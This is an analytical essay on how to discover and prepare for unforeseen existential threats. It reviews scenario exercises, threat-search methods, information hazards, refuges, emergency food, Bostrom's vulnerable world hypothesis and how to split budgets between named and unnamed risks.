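The US government's terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and the instructions specify the street corner, the hour and the wind. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose routinely making such estimates for disasters involving AI. They worry about the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones, which they call the Lucretius problem.

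They divide possible disasters into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves disasters from the first group to the second. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost, and decision-makers combine the results. The two teams repeat the process, learning from each other's work. In the simplest version of the model, if N disasters happen over some period and the losses are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

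X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

The average loss per year is then the yearly rate of disasters multiplied by the average cost of one. Suppose an industry has had a serious accident once every 50 years, at an average cost of $10 billion. Its average loss is $200 million a year. Now suppose a scenario team describes an accident that nobody has seen, and underwriters give it a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and a cost of $2 trillion. This adds $2 billion a year, ten times the figure based on past accidents alone. But if the underwriters' probability could be ten times too high or too low, the right addition might be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion.

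Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, which seems sensible, since people who have spent weeks on a story may start to believe it. They also want the stories to include a lot of causal detail, partly because it can correct excessive fear. If a disaster requires five steps, and each has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. Someone who hears only that AI might cause a disaster has no such steps to examine. But a low estimate for one story is weak evidence about the many other ways a similar disaster could happen.

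In their model, the process gives more complete estimates than past events alone if the costs of writing and assessing scenarios meet certain assumptions. But the mathematics doesn't help a writer imagine something new. The Atlanta exercise, for example, combines a car bomb with radioactive material, both of which people already understood.

### Could an AI do the imagining?

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help with this process. There seems to be no published test of whether an AI system can identify a major threat that experts have missed. The closest test they mention is a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams of researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The exercise tested whether a model could help with a familiar kind of attack, and used systems much weaker than those of 2026.

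Wintle and colleagues thought that AI was making slow progress in detecting new issues and that computers might never outperform people at understanding language. That view now looks far too pessimistic. Current models can connect papers that share an idea but no keywords, which might have helped the chemists and biologists who each knew only part of the danger from mirror bacteria.

A fair test would use threats that have already been discovered. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1974 and ask it which products in everyday use might harm the whole planet. It would be impressive if the model singled out CFCs and explained why. The researchers would also have to count everything else it proposed, because a model that lists a thousand products will probably include CFCs.

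Checking proposed threats could be the hardest part of the search. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 threats, of which five are real, and reviewers judge each proposal correctly 95 percent of the time. They would accept about 500 false threats along with the real ones, and someone would have to study them all more closely.

### Has any method found a major threat first?

A search succeeds if it reveals a real danger earlier than ordinary research would have, while people can still act. No horizon scan, classification or scenario exercise seems to have done this for an existential threat. The deliberate search that led to the warning about mirror bacteria comes closest, but it revived an old idea.

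A method can produce many false alarms and still be worth using. If it costs $1 million to check a candidate threat properly, and only one candidate in 1,000 is real, finding a real threat costs $1 billion on average. That is a lot for a university but little compared with the damage from a global catastrophe.

Estimating how many threats a search has missed is harder, but a method from biology might help. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two panels working independently could do the same with threats. Suppose the first panel lists 20 real threats and the second lists 15, with ten on both lists. The second panel has found half of the first panel's threats. If it has also found half of all threats, the total would be 30. The two lists contain 25 different threats, so five would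 be missing.

The calculation assumes that the panels search independently. If their members have read the same papers and been to the same conferences, the lists might have 14 threats in common. The estimated total would then be about 21, the same as the number of different threats on the lists, and the search would look complete even if dozens remained. A threat that neither panel could have thought of wouldn't affect the calculation.

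### Who is doing the looking?

Cremer and Kemp argue that the people who study existential risk are too alike, and that this affects their work. They say analytic moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels, although the subject needs many disciplines. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a varied group of problem-solvers could outperform a more uniform group whose members were individually better.

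Published lists of global risks offer some support for the idea that people find threats close to their own expertise. The consultancy Eurasia Group, which relies on its own geopolitical experts, names a political revolution in the United States as its top risk for 2026. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* begins with climate change, followed by ecosystem collapse. According to Jehn, Britain's Ministry of Defence considers competition between great powers the most influential trend of the next three decades. However, these organizations asked different questions about different periods, so their contributors' expertise can explain only part of the difference between the lists.

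Cremer and Kemp also think the field's categories are arbitrary. Researchers often separate direct existential risks from "risk factors" that only make a catastrophe more likely. A danger counts as direct only if someone can describe how it could kill everyone or permanently ruin the future. A speculative danger may pass this test because nobody can yet rule it out, while a better-documented one such as climate change may not. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field looking for one hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing science fiction". They would rather ask how much any process adds to the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable society already is.

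Their example is a plan to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or a volcanic eruption stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had been holding back would arrive very quickly. A researcher who studied each hazard separately could miss this danger, since the spraying may not look like a global catastrophic threat. Dal Prá's panel included the danger among its 15 underexplored risks. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* takes a similar approach, tracing much of the danger to hazards and weaknesses that develop together within the global system.

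No one seems to have published a direct reply to these points, but others had already considered some of them. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that too much attention to some risks could blind researchers to others, but thought the field could study sudden disasters, slow decline and more theoretical dangers at the same time. Avin had also tried to classify threats by the systems they affect. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge this classification but say researchers have made little use of such frameworks.

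Hong and Page's result may not apply to unconceived threats, because their model assumes that everyone can recognize a better answer once somebody proposes it. Even specialists may need years to decide whether a newly proposed threat is real. The case for including more disciplines doesn't depend on that model, as the work on mirror bacteria shows. There is less evidence on whether diversity of nationality, class or gender helps. Wintle and colleagues consider demographic diversity a good proxy for differences in how people think, and suggest inviting ideas through an open call online. Comparing the lists of threats produced by mixed and uniform panels would be a simple way to test whether such diversity helps.

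Some of Cremer and Kemp's advice would make the search harder. They suggest a threshold of plausibility, so that the field doesn't waste its resources on "highly improbable or fictional events". Atomic bombs were fictional when Wells wrote about them in 1914. A threshold makes sense for deciding which threats deserve a large budget, but researchers who applied it before anyone had studied an idea for a few weeks would reject some of the ideas they most need to examine.

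### Should anyone publish what they find?

Anyone who searches for new threats may create an information hazard, which is a risk that arises when people spread true information that someone could use to cause harm. Avin and colleagues note that growing access to ideas, designs and equipment could let someone make and release a home-grown pathogen. Cremer and Kemp mention a scan for the World Health Organization that identified life-science research open to misuse, such as using AI to find new pathogens. Regulators can use such a list to decide what to watch, but an attacker could also get ideas from it. Carpenter and colleagues' method has the same problem, because the causal detail that helps an underwriter estimate the loss from an attack might also help someone carry it out.

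Publicizing a threat is more likely to reduce the danger if the threat would probably come from an accident rather than from malice. Suppose a technology has a hidden flaw with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster by accident. Publishing the flaw would let engineers halve that risk, but it would also create a 0.2 percent chance that someone exploits the flaw deliberately. The total risk would fall from 1 percent to 0.7 percent. If the chance of an accident were only 0.1 percent, publishing would raise the total to 0.25 percent.

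Wintle and colleagues argue for openness because governments may keep an analysis confidential for security or political reasons, which can delay a response. Officials who suspect a new oyster disease, for example, may say nothing for fear of hurting trade, while the disease spreads. When many people can analyse the same reports in public, they can warn others sooner. Cremer and Kemp add that secrecy does other harm. In their view, secrecy about nuclear weapons in the United States weakened democratic control of the military and had little demonstrable effect in stopping other countries from getting the weapons.

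Cremer and Kemp also worry that once a threat is published, leaders could use the fear of extinction to justify taking emergency powers and keeping them. One study they cite found that death tolls were higher where governments used more emergency provisions after natural disasters, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Cremer and Kemp criticize Bostrom for discussing constant surveillance of everyone as a defence against future inventions, since an authoritarian government could adopt the idea, though they acknowledge that some readers take it as a thought experiment.

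Others would leave more to scientists' judgment. Jo Husbands, who works on biosecurity, argues in Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's account that researchers should consider how their work could be misused as part of their ordinary responsibilities, just as they avoid plagiarism. This needs no new law, and the people who understand the research best would make the decision. It is less reliable when several groups discover the same danger. If ten groups each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 65 percent. Such groups therefore have a reason to consult each other before any of them decides.

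Researchers can also publish in stages. People who find a flaw in software often tell its maker first and wait for a repair before they describe it publicly. The scientists worried about mirror bacteria consulted other experts for almost three years before they published their warning. They had time because nobody could yet build such an organism. A small private group is less likely to leak, but it has fewer people who might notice that the threat isn't real or who know how to defend against it.

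## What can be done about a threat that no one can name?

Engineers often protect structures against failures they have not foreseen. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tons, they may limit the load to 50, or even 10. The margin helps whether the problem is bad steel, a flood or a mistake in the calculations. In *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (2014), the philosopher Karim Jebari proposes protecting humanity in the same way. He also recommends several barriers that fail for different reasons, as a castle might have a moat, high walls and a secret way out.

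### Refuges

Jebari proposes an underground refuge for about 150 people, far from any city. It would have indoor farms, supplies for decades and a small nuclear reactor that could run for 30 years without new fuel. It would have to be occupied at all times, because a germ could act so slowly that people fleeing to the refuge would already be infected by the time anyone knew there was a pandemic. Citizens chosen by lot, like jurors, would serve for about a year, after a few weeks in quarantine. To gauge the cost, Jebari uses an American missile submarine, which has a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the refuge would be far cheaper than a colony of 80 people on the Moon, which he estimates would cost $700 billion to build and $150 billion a year to run.

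A $20 billion refuge that saved 150 people would cost about $133 million per life, even if the catastrophe were certain to happen. The case for building one therefore depends on the generations who might descend from the survivors, and on whether the refuge would make the difference between recovery and extinction.

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, doubts that refuges would often help. He goes through the catastrophes that researchers have proposed and asks in which of them people in a refuge would survive and could then aid recovery in ways that nobody outside could. A hostile superintelligent AI would probably have little trouble finding them, and a strangelet that converted the Earth would convert the refuge too. A nearby supernova might do such lasting damage that they could never usefully come out. Earthquakes and hurricanes leave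 so many survivors that recovery would not depend on a refuge.

That leaves few cases in which a refuge might hold the only survivors. Beckstead finds two candidates, a pandemic engineered to kill everyone and a cobalt bomb, which is a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lived fallout. He is sceptical of both. Other people are already well placed to survive. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live in isolation, submarine crews can stay underwater for more than 90 days, and Switzerland has communal shelters for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. But isolated peoples might never rebuild an industrial civilization, and Beckstead thinks this is one of the better arguments for a refuge.

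Jebari hopes that refuges would also work against disasters nobody has foreseen. Beckstead replies that if refuges would help in almost none of the known disasters, we should assume by default that they would help in few of the unknown ones. Mirror bacteria, which are not on his list, are a small test of this argument. If they spread through the soil and killed crops and animals, people in an ordinary shelter would run out of food long before it was safe to leave, as Beckstead would expect. But people with filtered air and indoor farms would have decades to look for a way to live outside. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, want refuges to have this kind of independence from the surface. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) proposes adapting nuclear submarines, which could supply energy, oxygen and fresh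 water for years, though food is less certain.

### Islands and food without sunlight

If a disaster leaves many survivors, they will mostly need food. Beckstead suspects that general stocks of food and equipment, or tests of ways to increase food production quickly, would do more good than refuges.

Large, remote islands have an advantage because the sea moderates their climate and their governments can close the borders. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of regional resilience, names New Zealand and Australia but excludes small islands such as Tuvalu, which are exposed to tsunamis and rising seas and have economies too small to support themselves. The Jerusalem Post describes a study that adds Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands as places where people might survive a nuclear winter. Boyd and Wilson, in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*,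 note that islands did relatively well against COVID-19, and argue that preparing Australia and New Zealand for a pandemic might also partly protect them from a nuclear winter.

New Zealand would still suffer in a severe nuclear winter. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, the country could cool by up to 5 °C, and models put crop losses at 8 to 61 percent. Cooling of 3 °C would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury by about 40 days, and grain might not ripen at all in the far south. New Zealand normally exports much of its food, so it might cope even with a 61 percent loss if farmers could still get fuel. But *No Place to Hide?* identifies fuel and medicine as weak points for islands that cannot make their own.

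People elsewhere would need foods that require little or no sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that combinations of cheap foods made with existing technology could provide an adequate diet without life-threatening deficiencies, although some vitamins and minerals might run short. This assumes that producers could increase output very quickly, which would require advance preparation.

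These preparations offer some protection against an unnamed threat that darkens the sky, but only if people survive to eat the food. They offer none against the destruction of the planet, and little against an intelligent adversary, which could attack the stores or wait for people to leave their shelters.

### An urn of inventions

Other proposals try to prevent the disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. The balls cannot be put back, because a technology cannot be uninvented. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck.

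Nick Bostrom asks readers to imagine that in 1933 Leo Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and anyone he told might have passed it on. If governments had closed the physics departments, the unemployed physicists would have spent their time guessing at the reason. Sooner or later any student could have destroyed a city.

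Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make countries cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, so the hypothesis covers many disasters that humanity would survive. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that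 it is false.

His classification depends on who would cause the disaster and why.

| Type | Example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home | The few who want destruction | Constant surveillance and policing |
| 2a | Whoever starts a nuclear war wins it | Governments that fear each other | An authority above governments |
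| 2b | Global warming of 15 or 20 °C | Billions of people who each gain a little | Rules that every country enforces |
| 0 | A physics experiment destroys the Earth | People who believe it is safe | Finding the mistake first |

Making people less violent would help only a little. Suppose a new weapon is equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million and so on. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could then lie anywhere across several powers of ten. If the range were five powers of ten, halving the number of willing attackers would prevent devastation in only about 6 percent of cases.

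### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom concludes that stabilizing a vulnerable world in general would take extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software scans the images and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send a drone or the police. At $140 per person per year, covering eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 1 percent of world GDP.

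Bostrom also argues against waiting until a danger is visible. The surveillance system would take many years to build, but a blogger might explain how to misuse a new biological discovery within days of its publication. International agreements are even slower. During the Cold War both sides accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet after decades of negotiation they still kept large arsenals. He considers building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off, though he grants that this too would make oppression more likely.

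If someone discovers an easy way to kill millions, a government that already watches everyone can start looking for signs of it at once. But until someone conceives of the threat, neither the software nor the officers would know which behaviour to treat as suspicious. Surveillance also does little about Bostrom's Type 0, the category closest to the hidden dangers of CFCs. By definition, the people responsible for a Type 0 threat would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they wrongly think the benefits outweigh the harms. A world government could make the same mistake, and no other country would be left to do things differently.

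The main objection is that these powers could cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom accepts that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, the regime might last forever, because it could forbid any experiment that might reveal a better way to live. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of this each year, the chance over a century would be about 9.5 percent. The government would then have to remove more than half of Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 to offset this. Cremer and Kemp call this kind of danger "response risk" and think the field currently poses a high level of it.

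Bostrom says he is adding one consideration in favour of these powers, not judging the whole case. But *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that the summary of his paper states plainly that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need worldwide surveillance. It argues that this surveillance would not help even if the hypothesis is true. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

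Ćirković adds, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, that oppression may create the people the surveillance is supposed to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The idea is plausible, but a novel can't show how large the effect would be.

In 2020 David Manheim, another of Bostrom's critics, proposed a "fragile world hypothesis". As technology advances, the systems people rely on become more complex and more dependent on each other, and a collapse may become likely without any single dangerous invention. If so, watching individuals would miss much of the problem. Keeping spare capacity and local stocks would help more, as would designing systems so that one part can fail without bringing down the rest. These measures cost money every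 year and show no benefit in most years. Jebari gives the example of farmers who keep similar animals because they grow fast and taste good. One new disease could kill a large share of these animals, but no individual farmer gains much by keeping a different breed.

### Protective technology first

A less drastic approach is to change the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which can help even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 30 years and a defence against it in 40, with a 2 percent chance of disaster each year in between. The total risk is about 18 percent. Delaying the dangerous technology by five years and bringing the defence forward by four would shorten the gap to one year and cut the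 risk to 2 percent.

Some choices seem easy. Bostrom advises against work on using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. He favours better monitoring for disease outbreaks. He also suggests that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

If no one has conceived of a threat, no one knows which technology to delay. Bostrom admits that his principle would make no sense if the colour of each ball in the urn came as a complete surprise, so he supposes that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour. But the clues can mislead. CFCs replaced poisonous or flammable refrigerants, so a committee that followed the principle in 1930 would probably have classed them as protective and tried to speed up their development.

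Ćirković thinks people could do better by mapping possible technologies and how each depends on others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. He compares this to the knowledge of a good mechanic, who does not know every detail of a car's thousands of parts but has a clear idea of which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail. He acknowledges the objection that if nobody has predicted a technology, it may have little connection with existing knowledge. He answers that experts have often called things impossible that soon became ordinary, so sceptics should have to prove their case.

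That seems to overrate the map. A mechanic has seen many broken cars, but nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by its own invention. Even a complete map of machines might have left out nuclear winter, which depends on how smoke behaves in the upper atmosphere. A map that showed where the dangerous inventions are would also help anyone who wanted one. Still, a partial map might have shown the chemists and biologists interested in mirror bacteria how close their combined work was bringing them to making them.

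It may be easier to identify protective technologies that don't depend on knowing the threat. Equipment that detects any unfamiliar pathogen, filters that remove particles of any origin, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine would all help against diseases nobody has described, but not against a dangerous physics experiment.

### Reserves

Money is even more flexible than equipment. MichaelDickens suggests a fund that would invest its money for decades or centuries and spend it only when the chance of an existential catastrophe seemed high enough. At 5 percent a year after inflation, $100 million would grow to about $1.15 billion in 50 years. But a war, a new law or careless trustees might end the fund. If the chance of losing everything were 1 percent a year, the fund would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting 50 years, and its expected value would then be about $690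 million.

A reserve helps only if there is time to use it. A billion dollars could pay for a great deal of research if scientists described a new danger ten years before it became possible, but it would be almost useless if the first sign of the danger were the disaster itself. Keeping money in reserve also means giving up whatever it could have achieved sooner, including research that might have revealed the danger in time.

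Using money well also takes people who know how. The Long-Term Future Fund closed because its managers were stepping back, even though it still had money. A permanent scientific team might therefore be a better reserve than a bank account. The warning about mirror bacteria took almost three years to prepare, partly because the people behind it had to find and persuade experts in one field after another. A team that already included ecologists, immunologists and chemists could have started sooner. Decades might pass between alarms, and in that time the team could check well-known safety arguments for errors.

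Pamlin and Armstrong, whom MichaelDickens quotes, recommend four general measures: sensors that detect trouble early, proper risk assessment in fields that might produce surprises, international coordination, and research on unknown risks. MichaelDickens concludes that unknown risks look important but that it is unclear what to do about them.

### What if other civilizations tried all this?

If a threat that destroys virtually every advanced civilization lies ahead of us, the others presumably set up committees, built shelters and stored food, and were destroyed anyway. *Future Filter Fatalism* argues that our adopting a precaution would then be evidence that it doesn't work, unless we are very unusual in adopting it.

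The EA Forum's entry on the Great Filter concludes that people should favour strategies that other civilizations would rarely try. James Miller and D. Felton make a similar point in a passage that Turchin and Yampolskiy quote at length in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. They say that other civilizations are most likely to have tried the cheapest and most promising precautions, so they suggest using knowledge that earlier civilizations could not have had. For example, if astronomers a billion years ago could not have detected dark energy because the universe had not yet expanded enough, we should look especially hard for a way to use that discovery. They also want astronomers to search for planets wrecked by physics experiments, since a ruined planet might reveal the danger.

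Turchin and Yampolskiy propose tossing coins to decide which technologies to develop. If every civilization reasons its way to the same mistake, a random choice might avoid it. The method can't work very well, because if it saved one civilization in ten and 100 had tried it, ten would have survived and we would probably see them. They therefore suggest about seven coin tosses for 100 lost civilizations, which gives 128 possible combinations. If only one combination is safe, the chance of survival is 1 in 128, which is better than no chance.

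They also warn that if every civilization abandoned its best plan and tossed coins, the coin-tossing might itself destroy them. They suggest first tossing another coin to decide whether to use the random strategy at all.

A larger problem is that a universal threat may not exist. Suppose the best ordinary plan gives humanity a 90 percent chance of survival if there is no universal threat, and none if there is. Suppose tossing coins instead lowers the first figure to 80 percent and raises the second to 1 in 128. Tossing coins is then the better choice only if the probability of a universal threat is above about 93 percent. At a probability of 2 percent, as in one of the earlier examples, it would reduce humanity's chance of survival by almost ten percentage points.

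Obvious precautions such as refuges and food reserves are still worth taking even if a universal threat is possible. They may be useless against that threat, but they could still save humanity from something less deadly. The possibility of a universal threat is also a reason to add a few cheap and unusual projects, such as the search for ruined planets, and to find out whether the Great Filter is ahead of us. The EA Forum entry recommends research on life elsewhere to help answer that question. Finding that the filter is probably behind us would make ordinary precautions look more promising, and the research costs little compared with a refuge.

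### Dividing the effort

Someone with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on named threats, such as engineered pandemics, and how much on general preparation for unnamed ones. The rule of thumb used earlier for money was that each doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress. If it holds here, so that each doubling removes the same fraction of either risk, the best split is in proportion to the size of the two risks. If general preparation is only a tenth as effective as work on named threats, the unnamed risk should count for a tenth as much.

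Ord attributes a fifth of his total risk estimate to unforeseen threats. Pamlin and Armstrong put unknown consequences at 0.1 percent, AI at 0 to 10 percent, and the other named threats they quantify at about 0.03 percent combined. The table shows the share of the budget that would go to unnamed threats.

| Estimates used | General work equally effective | General work a tenth as effective |
|---|---|---|
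| Ord | 20% | 2.4% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, AI at 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, AI at 0% | 77% | 25% |

The answer depends at least as much on the risk from AI and how effective general work is as on the size of the unknown risk. MichaelDickens thinks known threats are easier to reduce, which favours the right-hand column. Even 2.4 percent of the $1.85 billion that private donors may give to AI safety this year would be about $45 million, more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its whole existence.

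The table also treats the two kinds of work as separate, but much of the best general preparation helps against named threats too. Research on growing food without sunlight is one example. Ord's estimates imply a combined risk of about 0.11 percent this century from the named threats that could darken the sky (nuclear war, supervolcanoes and asteroids). If such food would also help with one in ten of the unforeseen threats, that would add 0.33 percentage points, and the research would address four times as much risk as the named threats alone. Pamlin and Armstrong estimate much lower risks, including from unknown threats, but the same calculation with their numbers gives a factor of about three. On either set of estimates, a funder who ignored the unknown risk would greatly undervalue this research.
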